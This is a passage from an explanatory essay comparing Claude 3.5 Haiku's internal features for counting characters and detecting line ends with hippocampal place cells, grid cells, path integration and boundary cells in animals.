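Placing the counts along a straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. Each step would have to be large enough to stand out from noise, and 150 such steps in one direction would make the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale these vectors between layers, which removes much of the difference in length. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, the vectors can have similar lengths and neighbours can still differ. Giving each count its own dimension would separate the counts fully, but would use 150 dimensions of a residual stream that also has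 to carry everything else about the text. The group argues that a rippled curve in a few dimensions is the best compromise.

A second kind of probe, which chose among the 150 possible counts, also had a root mean squared error of about 5 characters. That is the length of "tin" with its space and full stop, so the count at this depth is too rough to settle every close decision. The estimate becomes more precise over the next layers.

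To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues set the activity along the curve's main directions to zero in one early layer. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing the count made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. Such a result can mislead when unrelated features share the same directions. They consider this less likely here because the count is active so much of the time that other features have little room to share its directions.

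In a finer experiment, they changed the count instead of removing it. The aluminium example stands at 42 characters, and Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79. Let μ₄₂ be the average activity at 42 characters and μ_c the average at some other count c. The group replaced the activity a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

which changes the count and leaves the rest of the information about the text in place. They did this in three adjacent early layers, at the last two tokens, "also" and "called". To keep the two consistent, they set the count for "also" six characters lower. Changing the activity within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

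Both experiments are strong evidence that Haiku uses the count, but they act on the curve as a whole, so they are weaker evidence about the ten features as separate units. To test a single feature as one might test a place cell, an experimenter would silence it and check whether errors appear only at the counts it covers.

### Ringing

Ten feature directions that lie close to a six-dimensional space cannot all be at right angles to each other. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is positive for neighbouring count features, negative for features further apart, and positive again for features even further apart. The probes and the average activity at each count follow the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing for the oscillation that appears around a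 sharp peak, for instance when one reproduces the peak from too few frequencies.

A small example on a circle shows how this happens. Represent each angle t by six coordinates:

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t) / √3.

Every such vector has length 1, and the similarity between two points that are t degrees apart is

K(t) = (cos t + cos 2t + cos 3t) / 3.

| Distance t | K(t) | With a shared component, (1 + 6K(t)) / 7 |
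|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0 | 0.14 |
| 75° | −0.44 | −0.23 |
| 90° | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| 120° | 0 | 0.14 |
| 180° | −0.33 | −0.14 |

At short distances, all three cosines are close to 1. They diverge as the distance grows, because cos 3t oscillates three times as fast as cos t. At 90°, cos t and cos 3t are 0 and cos 2t is −1, so K(t) is −0.33. At 120°, cos t and cos 2t are both −0.5, but cos 3t is back at 1, so K(t) is 0. At 180°, the three cosines are −1, 1 and −1, and K(t) is −0.33 again. Each cosine averages to zero around the circle, so negative values elsewhere must offset the high peak at 0°.

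The rebound in K(t) barely rises above zero. The last column of the table includes a seventh coordinate that is the same for every point. With this coordinate, the similarity at 120° is clearly positive, and the signs alternate.

The counts in Haiku lie on an open curve instead of a circle, and the features widen, so the formula only approximates them. Gurnee and colleagues found that waves like these explain at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the best set of the same number of directions. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with forces that pulled each point towards its six nearest neighbours on each side and pushed it away from all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them showed ringing. In Haiku, the central peak narrows from layer 0 to layer 3 and the ringing gets stronger, as this account predicts.

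Ringing in Haiku comes from packing 150 distinguishable counts into a few dimensions. Place cells give no reason to expect it, because each is a separate neuron with its own axis in the space of firing rates, and a firing rate cannot be negative. Suppose Gaussian tuning curves of width s cover a track densely and evenly. The similarity between the population's responses at two positions a distance d apart is then exp(−d²/4s²), which falls steadily towards zero as d increases. Subtracting the average response would make the values for distant positions negative, but would not make them rise again.

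The strengths of the ten features resemble the firing of place cells, since they are never negative and each rises and falls as the count increases. But the ringing is in the features' directions, so a plot of the tuning curves alone would not show it. Researchers have seen similar ripples in how networks represent colours, dates, years and the orientation of curves, none of which are places. Gurnee and colleagues describe Haiku's position signals as partly "unique to the constraints of the residual stream".

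### Remapping, multiple fields, noise and two dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "the analogies are not perfect" but do not say where they fail. Place cells have several well-known properties besides a peaked tuning curve, and remapping is the most distinctive.

Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues (2018), in *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*, distinguish several kinds of remapping. In global remapping, the fields change completely between environments. In *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment*, researchers moved mice between two circular tracks with different cues. Of 58 cells with fields on both tracks, only 3 per cent kept their field in the same place. Smaller changes to the environment can cause partial remapping, in which some cells change their fields and others do not. In rate remapping, the fields stay where they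 are but the firing rates within them change. Stefan Leutgeb and collaborators saw this when they changed the shape or colour of an enclosure but left it in the same room. Because of remapping, the active cells indicate the environment as well as the place.

The closest equivalent to an environment in Haiku is the kind of document, including its line width. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that respond over the same range, about 20–45 characters into the line. One responds at all line widths, another mainly when the lines are long, and the third mainly when the end of the line is close. Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting. It resembles rate remapping in that the range stays the same while the strength of the response depends on the context. Gurnee and colleagues do not draw this comparison, and it is limited because the first feature does not depend on line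 width.

Each of the three features also responds over the same range of character counts whatever the line width. In O'Keefe and Burgess's rectangular boxes, many place fields stretched or shrank along with the box. A count feature that did the same would respond at, say, a third of the way along any line.

The group plotted the features only for prose with artificial line breaks, so whether anything like global remapping occurs in Haiku is unknown. One could test this by plotting the same ten curves for source code, emails and verse and checking whether the peaks move. The peaks may well stay in place, since many other features can identify the kind of document and the count features do not need to. One form of remapping has no direct counterpart in Haiku, because it depends on lasting effects of experience and Haiku's weights stay fixed as it processes text. Latuske and colleagues describe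 this form in rats whose cylinder had a white card on the wall, which experimenters sometimes replaced with a black one. On the first day, the place fields mostly rotated. Over the following days, more of them changed completely, and this did not reverse.

Many place cells also have more than one field. *Comparing Mouse and Rat Hippocampal Place Cell Activities and Firing Sequences* reports multiple fields in 12 per cent of rat cells and 36 per cent of mouse cells on the short track. Cells tend to have more fields in larger spaces. In Tanni and colleagues' boxes, the average rose from 1.28 fields per cell in the smallest to 2.28 in the largest. Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, also found several fields per cell in a larger box. A cell with several fields does not identify a place by itself, so they argue that the hippocampus must use an ensemble code.

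The most extreme case comes from bats in a 200-metre tunnel. *Multiscale representation of very large environments in the hippocampus of flying bats* (Eliav, Maimon and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 4.9 fields per cell in each direction of flight. Only 12 per cent of the cells had a single field overall. The fields were between 0.6 and 32 metres long, and a cell's largest field could be 20 times the size of its smallest. The cells also fired differently in the two directions, which has no equivalent in the model because it reads a line in only one direction.

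Each count feature, by contrast, has a single range. But the group selected features partly for their smooth curves, which may have excluded irregular ones. A line of 150 characters is also a small environment for a count accurate to about 5. Eliav and colleagues calculate that covering the bats' natural flyways with single fields of laboratory size would take about 10¹³ neurons, or 10⁸ times as many as the relevant part of the hippocampus contains. Ten features are enough to cover a line in Haiku, so giving each one several ranges would have little benefit. Much longer stretches of text, such as paragraphs without line breaks, would better test whether features can have several ranges. The closest thing to a second field in the existing data is ringing, in which the response of each 150-way probe rises again slightly at some distance from its peak.

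The firing of a place cell also varies greatly from one pass through its field to the next. If spikes occurred independently at the average rate for each position, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. *Place cell discharge is extremely variable during individual passes of the rat* (1998) reports that cells characteristically fire much more or much less on a given pass than this model predicts. In *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*, the variance was between 3.2 and 3.4 times the Poisson value. With nine spikes expected, the typical deviation would be about 5.5 spikes instead of 3. Some of this variation may carry other information. *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex* (2025), for example, studies rats on a rotating arena, where hippocampal activity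 alternates between signalling the rat's location in the room and its location on the arena.

Haiku's features have no spiking noise, because the same text produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding errors. The "intrinsic noise" that Gurnee and colleagues describe in the count is an error of about 5 characters, which comes from differences between texts that have the same count. Averaging over an animal's repeated passes reduces the noise of a place cell, but averaging over repeated runs would not help with Haiku, because a line that produces an error once will produce the same error every time. The tuning curves show only average activations. The counterpart of the place-cell measurements would be the spread of each feature's activation at a fixed count, together with a check of whether other properties of the text explain that spread.

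Most experiments on place cells use open boxes, where each cell's field covers a patch of floor. In flying bats, each field covers a volume of air. *3D Hippocampal Place Field Dynamics in Free-Flying Echolocating Bats* shows six neurons whose fields together span most of the space in which one bat flew. A page of text has two dimensions, like the floor of a box, and a feature that closely resembled a place cell recorded there would respond at, say, the fortieth character of the third line. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether features respond this way in prose.

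In tables written in Markdown, a plain-text format that separates columns with vertical bars, the researchers found one family of features for particular rows and another for particular columns. In larger tables, the representations of row and column number also showed ringing. Each row or column feature marks a band of the table, while a two-dimensional place field would mark a single spot. A table with ten rows and ten columns needs 20 band features, compared with 100 if each feature marked one spot. The hippocampus may also treat the two dimensions partly separately, since Tanni and colleagues found that a field's width in one direction depended on the distance to the wall in that direction and not on the distance to the other walls. But the researchers studying Haiku searched specifically for row and column features, so they could have missed features that respond to a single spot in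 the table.

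## Path integration and how a transformer computes position

The character-count features of Claude 3.5 Haiku respond much like place cells on a track, but a tuning curve does not show how a system computed its position. An animal in the dark can track its position by adding each movement to a stored estimate. Haiku's early layers instead recompute the count at every token from the tokens before it.

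### Adding up movements

Path integration requires a state that persists between movements, and a signal for the speed and direction of the latest movement. Each update has the form

x̂ₜ = x̂ₜ₋₁ + vₜ + eₜ,

where x̂ is the estimated position, v the latest movement and e the error made in adding it. Hardcastle, Ganguli and Giocomo (2015), in *Environmental Boundaries as an Error Correction Mechanism for Grid Cells*, trace the idea to Darwin. The term originally referred to updating a stored vector that points to a home base, according to *Spatial representations of place cells in darkness are supported by path integration*. With such a vector, an animal can return in a straight line after a winding outward trip.

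The animal stores only its current position estimate instead of a record of the journey. It cannot remeasure an earlier step, so every error stays in the estimate. If the errors are independent and typically 1 cm, the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, typically reaching 10 cm after 100 steps and 20 cm after 400. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps.

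Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that each fire at many places arranged in a triangular lattice. *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* reports the square-root pattern in these cells. As animals ran in darkness, the drift in the angle of the grid signal grew as the square root of the distance travelled.

Drift also affects where animals go. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, trained 17 mice to leave a home base, find a lever whose location kept changing, press it and return for food. In darkness, the mice made larger errors in heading home when they had searched for longer. The movement direction represented in their grid cells also drifted, and this drift predicted which way a mouse would head.

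Landmarks can correct the estimate. Hardcastle and colleagues recorded grid cells in mice exploring a one-metre-square box and measured how far each spike fell from the centre of the nearest firing field. On trips of more than a minute away from the walls, this distance averaged 1.12 field radii in the 20 seconds after the mouse left a wall and 1.29 in the 20 seconds before it reached one again. After the mouse reached the wall, the distance was small again.

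The clearest comparison with a line of text comes from an experiment by Gothard and collaborators. *Neural Dynamics Indicate Parallel Integration of Environmental and Self-Motion Information* (Laptev and Burgess, 2019) describes and models it. Rats ran back and forth along a track between a start box and a reward at the far end. While a rat was running towards the reward, the experimenters moved the box, so the rat began its next run from a new position. Early in that run, the rat's place cells fired according to its distance from the box, sometimes for about a metre, although the box was behind the rat and out of sight. The activity then shifted until it matched the landmarks at the far end. When the box was far from its usual position, this shift was an abrupt jump.

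### How Haiku counts characters

In a line of text, the last newline corresponds to the start box, and each token moves the position forward by its length. Haiku's initial vector for each token already contains that token's length. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens with the same number of characters, from 1 to 14, and found that the averages lie on a roughly circular path with a ripple. They also found features for short, medium and long tokens.

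A single attention head could turn these lengths into an exact count. In a toy construction by Gurnee and colleagues, the head gives each token since the newline a fixed share α of its attention and leaves the rest on the newline. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and each token contributes a vector u multiplied by its length ℓ. After j tokens, the output is

α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ)u.

With α = 0.05 and eight tokens totalling 42 characters, 60 per cent of the attention stays on the newline and the output is 2.1u. If a token of three characters follows, the output at that token is 2.25u. The head computes the total in one weighted sum, without using the previous total. The construction works for at most 1/α tokens, which is 20 here. It also places all counts along a straight line, which makes neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

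The heads in Haiku's first layer (layer 0) are cruder than this, but they work together. Each attends only to the newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The split of attention between the newline and recent tokens gives a rough count of the tokens in the line, which the head converts to characters at about 4 per token. The head also adjusts this estimate based on whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

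Gurnee and colleagues describe one of these heads, L0H1, in detail. For about the first four tokens of a line, it attends to the newline, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. Once its attention has left the newline, its default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each, including spaces. It favours counts of 10 to 35 instead if the tokens it attends to have fewer than 4 characters, and counts above 40 if they have 5 or more. When it attends to both the newline and other tokens, its output is a mixture.

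The last line of the aluminium example is "element with atomic number 13, also called". If each word, the number and the comma are one token each, and each space belongs to the token after it, the token lengths are 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters, which add up to 42.

| Token | Tokens since newline | True count | Main target of attention | Counts that L0H1 favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| element | 1 | 7 | newline | 5–20 |
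| atomic | 3 | 19 | newline | 5–20 |
| 13 | 5 | 29 | newline and recent tokens | a mixture |
| called | 8 | 42 | recent tokens | above 40 |

At "called", six of the eight tokens are long and two are short, so the correction pushes the estimate above 40. A line of eight two-letter words would have only 23 characters. L0H1 would start from the same default of 40, but the short tokens would shift its output to the range of 10 to 35.

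This head helps little late in a long line of text. Once its attention has moved off the newline, its default stays at 40 characters no matter how many tokens follow, although sixteen tokens of five characters make 80. Other heads' attention moves off the newline later, so they can distinguish higher counts. The output of each head in layer 0 lies almost along a straight line, and adding these outputs produces the curve on which Haiku represents the count.

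Several heads together estimate the count much better than one head does. Five heads in layer 0 predict it with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, going from five heads to eleven would reduce the typical error from about 11 characters to between 7 and 8. Gurnee and colleagues focused on attention because it affects the count four times as much as the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

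### Why this is not a running total

The count is 35 at "also" and 42 at the next token, "called". A path integrator would get 42 by adding 7 to the stored 35. Layer 0 cannot do this because the 35 is not yet available when the layer begins. The layer processes all the tokens from their initial vectors, and the heads at "called" collect the lengths of earlier tokens directly.

The heads in layer 1 work in a similar way, but they also use layer 0's estimates, so one token's count can influence a later token's. The number of these successive updates cannot exceed the number of layers, whereas a rat updates its estimate at every step. A transformer can also attend to every earlier token in its context, while a path-integrating animal has only its estimate.

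Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for step-by-step updating in a harder task. They trained transformers to work out the order of a few objects after a series of shuffles. They found no evidence that the models applied the shuffles one at a time, which would take another layer for each shuffle. Instead, the models combined neighbouring shuffles into pairs, pairs into fours and fours into eights, so eight shuffles took three rounds. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which takes a fixed number of layers because it only requires a sum. Character counting is also a sum, so the order of the tokens does not affect the total and the model does not have to process them in sequence.

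A recurrent network receives one input at a time and has no access to earlier ones, so it has to carry information forward in its state. Ventura, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network*, gave such a network a letter from a scattered set and the displacement to the next letter, and had it predict that letter. The network never received an absolute position, but a simple classifier could read both the current and the next position perfectly from its first layer. After 100 steps, the network predicted the right letter for 99.2 per cent of displacements that it had not yet encountered in that scene. This is much closer to path integration in an animal, because the network retains earlier displacements only in its state.

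Errors that grow along the line would not be enough to show that Haiku keeps a running total, because a model that recomputed the count from scratch at each token could also produce them. Suppose such a model estimated the count as 4.5 characters per token, and actual token lengths typically differed from this by 2.5 characters. Its typical error would be 5 characters after four tokens and 10 after sixteen. A better test would be to change the count at one token and then read the counts at later tokens in the same line. In a path integrator, the full change would persist until a landmark corrected it. In Haiku, the layer-0 estimates at later tokens would not change, so any effect would have to come through the later layers.

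### The "@@" illusion

If Haiku uses the newline as the starting point for its count, another symbol that attracts the same heads should disturb the count. To find one, Gurnee and colleagues examined the counting heads in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program's source code, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. This makes sense because "@@" is a delimiter in diffs, and the count may need to start somewhere other than the newline.

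The group then inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line length. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break.

They tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions to find out whether any odd insertion would do this. Without an insertion, the probability of a newline was 0.79. Most sequences reduced it moderately and left the newline as the most likely next token. A few, mostly those associated with code or delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}", reduced it substantially. Half of the sequences were one character repeated, which made no clear difference. The sequences that drew the counting heads away from the newline tended to have larger effects on the prediction.

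This correlation supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't rule out another. A code symbol may also suggest that the text is no longer prose, which could make a line break less likely regardless of the count. A second experiment tested length more directly by having Haiku pick the shorter of two texts. The illusion occurred there too. But when the part after "@@" was itself longer than the other text, Haiku picked the other text, as expected if it measured from "@@".

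The error differs from drift in how it arises. Drift builds up from many small errors, and a longer journey gives it more time to grow. The illusion comes from a single symbol. If a false starting point stood 20 characters into a 42-character line, a count from there would be 20 characters too low straight away, and it would stay 20 too low as the line went on. (In Haiku the heads divide their attention between the two starting points, so the actual error could be smaller.)

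The closest match among the animal experiments is the displaced start box, which made place cells signal the wrong position from the start of the run. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues' mice reached the lever, their grid cells re-anchored to it, and the whole grid pattern shifted. Both are cases of measuring from a different reference point. Gurnee and colleagues compare "@@" to visual illusions in which the context changes how long a line looks, though they do not claim a direct analogy.

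### Two ways of learning a grid

Counting characters involves movement in only one direction. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to animal navigation, in which a transformer had to track steps north, south, east and west. They trained versions of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on walks through 4 × 4 grids. Each square had a random two-letter name, and the names changed between walks, so the model could not memorise a map in its weights.

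The Foraging Model learned to predict the next steps of random walks. Two other models learned to produce the shortest path between two squares when given a walk through the grid. One was trained only on walks that visited every square exactly once. The other started from that model's weights and was trained further on random walks.

The Foraging Model developed something like a map. By layer 8, a linear probe could read a square's coordinates from the model's activity with an R² of 0.93, and the directions for the two coordinates were nearly perpendicular. The model predicted the next step with 98.3 per cent accuracy on 5 × 5 grids, which were not in its training data. The first shortest-path model represented squares on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal midline almost identically, and it failed most tests outside its training conditions.

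To test whether the models still needed the movements once they had a position, Baumgartner and colleagues set the activity at all earlier direction words to zero, starting at different layers. The Foraging Model had to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. Its accuracy was close to zero when the zeroing started in early layers, but starting at layer 8 or later made no difference. In the shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually as the zeroing started later, and the models depended on the direction words in all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that these models compute position through "ongoing path integration" rather than using a stable map.

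That use of the term is questionable. An animal that path-integrates no longer needs its earlier movements, because its current position estimate already includes them. The Foraging Model meets this condition from layer 8 onwards, and Baumgartner and colleagues also compare it to the way mammals integrate self-motion into an absolute position. A model that needs the direction words in every layer still depends on the earlier movements, so it doesn't meet the condition.

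The experiment does not fully establish what either kind of model does. Setting a direction word's activity to zero removes everything the model has stored there, which could include a position it has already computed. The tasks also differ, and a shortest-path model may need the walk in late layers to plan its answer, even if it worked out the positions earlier. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism behind the shortest-path models' failures, and that most of the Foraging Model's intermediate computation remains unknown.

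Larger language models not trained on grids mostly combine relationships only when they have to answer a question. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". A model could work out Carol's place in the family as it reads, which the paper calls "directly analogous to path integration", or it could store the two relationships separately and combine them later.

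To tell these apart, Qin and colleagues ran the models on a second text in which Beth was Alice's mother, which made Carol Alice's sister. They then copied the internal activity for the second relationship, "has daughter Carol", from this text into the first. If that activity already contained Carol's place relative to Alice, the model should now treat Carol as a sister. Most results matched the original text, where Carol is a granddaughter, so the models had stored the links and combined them when asked. In some cases, mainly in the family-tree tasks, answers shifted towards the second text and sometimes matched it closely, which Qin and colleagues cannot explain.

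### An architecture that path-integrates

One can also build the running sum into a transformer. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, started from a common method of encoding token order called RoPE, which rotates each token's query and key vectors by an angle that increases by the same amount at every token. The attention between two tokens then depends on how many tokens apart they are. A MapFormer learns how far each token should turn the angle. The total angle at token t is

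θₜ = ω(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ),

where Δ is the movement assigned to a token and ω a learned scale.

Suppose a step east adds 10° and a step west subtracts 10°. After two steps east and two west, the angle returns to its starting value, so a query from the final square aligns with the key from the first. The model can then retrieve what was observed there, even though several tokens separate the two visits. A real MapFormer uses many such angles at different scales and can track two dimensions. Rotations in a plane give the same result in any order, so the model can compute all the sums in parallel during training. For relationships where order matters, such as those in a family tree, it has to combine the steps one after another.

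Rambaud and colleagues tested the models on walks in which action words alternated with random objects, without labelling which were which. The models had to predict the object whenever the walk returned to a square. On two-dimensional grids, single-layer MapFormers that could track both dimensions were right every time in the training conditions, and at least 99 per cent of the time on walks twice as long through sparser grids twice as wide. A four-layer transformer with RoPE scored 82 and 68 per cent on the same two tests. The movement values that one MapFormer learned were opposite for opposite directions and close to zero for objects.

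On ordinary text, a 12-layer MapFormer predicted the next token slightly better than the same model with RoPE (perplexity 18.79 against 19.14; lower is better), but it showed no clear improvement on a test of grammar. If such a model assigned each token a movement proportional to its length, the difference between two tokens' angles would give the number of characters between them, and the model could easily count characters from the last newline. The better perplexity does not show that the model learned this or any other interpretable sum.

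A MapFormer keeps a running total, as in the animal equation, since each new angle is the previous one plus the latest movement. It has no neural noise to cause drift, but an error in a learned movement would still accumulate. If a step east were 1 per cent longer than a step west, a walk of 100 steps east and 100 back would end one step away from its start. A rat could correct such an error when it reached a familiar wall. In the navigation model that Rambaud and colleagues examined, objects leave the angle almost unchanged, so recognising one would not correct the position.

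## Boundary cells and how the model detects the end of a line

Whether the next word fits on a line depends on how many characters are left. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond at set distances from the line limit. They compare these features to boundary cells, which in Burgess's model drive the firing of place cells. In Haiku the order is reversed, because the model calculates the distance to the limit from the character count and the line width.

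### How boundary cells could drive place cells

A boundary vector cell has a preferred distance d and a preferred compass direction φ. In the version of the model that *Dynamic Updating of Cognitive Maps via Traces of Experience in the Subiculum* uses, a short stretch of wall at distance r in direction θ adds to the cell's firing in proportion to

exp(−(r − d)² / 2σ²) · exp(κ cos(θ − φ)).

The first factor is a Gaussian tuning curve for distance. The second is its circular equivalent for direction, and κ sets how narrow it is. The firing rate is the sum of the contributions from all the walls and doesn't depend on which way the animal is facing. The width σ increases linearly with d, so cells that prefer distant walls are less precise.

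Suppose a place cell has two such inputs, one peaking 30 cm from the west wall and the other 30 cm from the east wall. Each has a peak of 1 and a width of 15 cm, and the place cell fires when their sum exceeds 1. In a box 60 cm long, both inputs peak in the middle, and the place field is about 35 cm long. Lengthening the box to 90 cm moves the peaks 30 cm apart, so the field grows to about 41 cm and the cell fires less within it. In the model, this is why many place fields stretched in O'Keefe and Burgess's rectangular boxes.

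Burgess (2025), in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, reports that four boundary vector cells were enough to reproduce a real place cell's firing in boxes of different shapes. The fitted model then predicted the cell's firing reasonably well in further arrangements of the box.

### Barriers, gaps and wine bottles

Stewart and colleagues tested the model's prediction that cells would gain a second field at a new barrier, and 42 of the 57 cells tested clearly did. They also pushed three square platforms together and then moved them 10 cm apart. The rats crossed the gaps without help, but all nine cells suitable for this test fired at the new edges too. In two cells recorded when rats first met the gaps, the extra fields appeared within a minute. These cells can therefore respond to an edge even if it is unfamiliar or does not block the animal's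 way.

It is less clear how the cells obtain the distance. An early model used the angle at which the animal looks down at the base of the wall. *Modeling Boundary Vector Cell Firing Given Optic Flow as a Cue* uses the movement of the visual scene as the animal runs. Vision cannot be the only source, because Stewart and colleagues' laboratory had also seen boundary vector cells fire in the dark. But those cells preferred short distances, so the rats could have felt the walls.

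Some of these cells also respond to objects that have been removed. Lever describes a cell that gained two fields when a colleague, Steven Poulter, put two wine bottles in the box. Both fields remained in the next trial, after Poulter had removed the bottles. Lever calls such neurons vector trace cells and regards them as boundary vector cells with a memory.

In 2008, Burgess visited the laboratory of Edvard and May-Britt Moser, where Trygve Solstad was recording cells that fired near walls. Burgess suggested inserting a barrier, and Solstad soon found the predicted second field. Edvard Moser still would not name the cells after the model, "because the theory could be wrong, but the data are the data", and chose the name "border cell". *Representation of Geometric Borders in the Entorhinal Cortex*, by Solstad and colleagues, describes them as firing close to a border and making up less than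 10 per cent of the local cells. Burgess now considers border cells a subset of boundary vector cells.

Gurnee and colleagues cite this paper for their comparison, but they describe cells that fire "at specific distances" from a boundary. That description fits boundary vector cells better than border cells.

Muessig, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields*, fitted the boundary vector cell model to 517 neurons from adult rats in a square box and classified 187 as boundary vector cells. Most preferred short distances, though some preferred distances up to half the width of the box. Cells that preferred distances over 10 cm had wider tuning, as the model assumes. But the preferred directions clustered around the directions of the four walls, whereas in a circular box they were spread evenly. The shape of the box therefore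 affects a cell's preferred direction, which in the model is a property of the cell itself.

Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026), in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, question whether boundary cells drive place cells. The subiculum, where Lever found boundary vector cells, is the main output region of the hippocampus, so its boundary responses may come from place cells. In their model, each subicular cell adds up the place-cell activity expected as the animal moves, giving the most weight to the near future. Rats tend to run along walls, so these predictions stretch along them.

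The same classification procedure labelled 41 per cent of 1,285 recorded neurons and 36 per cent of the simulated ones as boundary cells. The simulated cells also had preferred directions that clustered around the walls, and they gained second fields at new barriers. The standard boundary-vector model does not produce this clustering because it spreads preferred directions evenly, though one could add it. The result shows that place cells could produce boundary responses, but not whether they do so in the brain.

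### Lining up the count with the line width

Haiku's boundary features appear about a third of the way through the model. They respond to the number of characters remaining in the line, regardless of the line width or the next word. A feature that prefers 5 remaining characters would respond most strongly after 45 characters in a 50-character line and after 115 in a 120-character line.

The model gets the line width from the newline tokens. Each one represents the number of characters since the previous newline, and a family of line-width features tiles this quantity much as the count features tile the current line. Gurnee and colleagues traced the boundary features to attention heads they call boundary heads, which compare the character count with the line width. The query from the current token contains the count, and the key from the newline contains the width. The head attends strongly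 to the newline when the count is slightly smaller than the width.

A two-dimensional example shows how a head can do this with fixed weights. Suppose the model places both numbers on one circle at 2 degrees per character, so count i is at the angle 2i and width k at 2k. The head's weights rotate the count by 10 degrees, which corresponds to 5 characters. The dot product of the rotated count and the width is then

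cos(2(k − i − 5)).

The match depends only on k − i, the number of characters remaining, and always peaks when 5 remain. The same weights therefore work for every line width. For a width of 50, the match is 1 at a count of 45, but still 0.87 at a count of 30, when 20 characters are left.

More dimensions make the peak sharper. The table compares the circle with the six-coordinate curve used earlier to explain ringing. That curve adds waves that oscillate two and three times as fast. To shift it by 5 characters, the weights rotate the first pair of coordinates by 10 degrees, the second by 20 and the third by 30.

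| Count i (width 50) | Characters remaining | Match on a circle | Match with three waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 45 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The difference matters because attention depends exponentially on the score. Suppose the head multiplies the match by 10 and the newline competes with one other token whose score is fixed. From a count of 45 to a count of 30, the odds of attending to the newline fall by a factor of about 4 on the circle and about 230 with three waves.

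If the count and the width were each a single number, the head could only scale, shift and multiply them. For a given width, the product rises steadily with the count, so it has no peak near the limit. It also ranks lines wrongly. At a count of 45, the product is 2,250 for a width of 50 and 4,500 for a width of 100, so the line with 55 characters left would score higher than the line with 5 left. Adding a constant coordinate would partly solve the problem by letting the head compute the difference i − k. But this score would also rise steadily, so no head could respond most strongly at a particular distance from the limit.

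In Haiku's residual stream, the count and the width lie on two mostly separate curves. The boundary head's query and key weights bring these curves together and shift one along the other. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by training a probe for each count and each width and comparing the probes' directions. In the residual stream, each count is most similar to the equal width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After the head's weights are applied, the similarity rises to nearly 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer showed almost none of this structure.

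Only some curves can be shifted along themselves by a linear map. The simulation that packed 100 points onto a sphere also produced a rippled curve, but Gurnee and colleagues note that in general no linear map shifts such a curve this way. Curves built from waves do allow the shift, as does the curve in Haiku. Efficient packing alone therefore does not explain the shape of Haiku's curve.

### Three heads with different offsets

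The output of a single boundary head is not enough to tell how many characters remain in the line. The output is a weighted sum of what the head copies from the newline and from other tokens, so it moves along a nearly straight line as attention shifts towards the newline. Two distances with the same attention give the same output. For example, one of Haiku's boundary heads gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining.

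In the example with three waves, a head with an offset of 11 can't distinguish a distance of 5 characters from one of 17, because its match is 0.90 at both. A second head with an offset of 5 resolves the ambiguity, because its match is 1 at 5 characters and 0.63 at 17. A single bell-shaped tuning curve has the same ambiguity, and a population code removes it in the same way.

Several layers of Haiku each have a set of boundary heads, usually about three, with different offsets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum traces a curve in a plane, with the numbers of characters remaining evenly spaced along the curve.

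This plane captures 92 per cent of the variance in the model's representation of the characters remaining. For the character count, six dimensions were needed to capture 95 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller range of distances, since they studied only distances below 40 characters but counts of up to 150.

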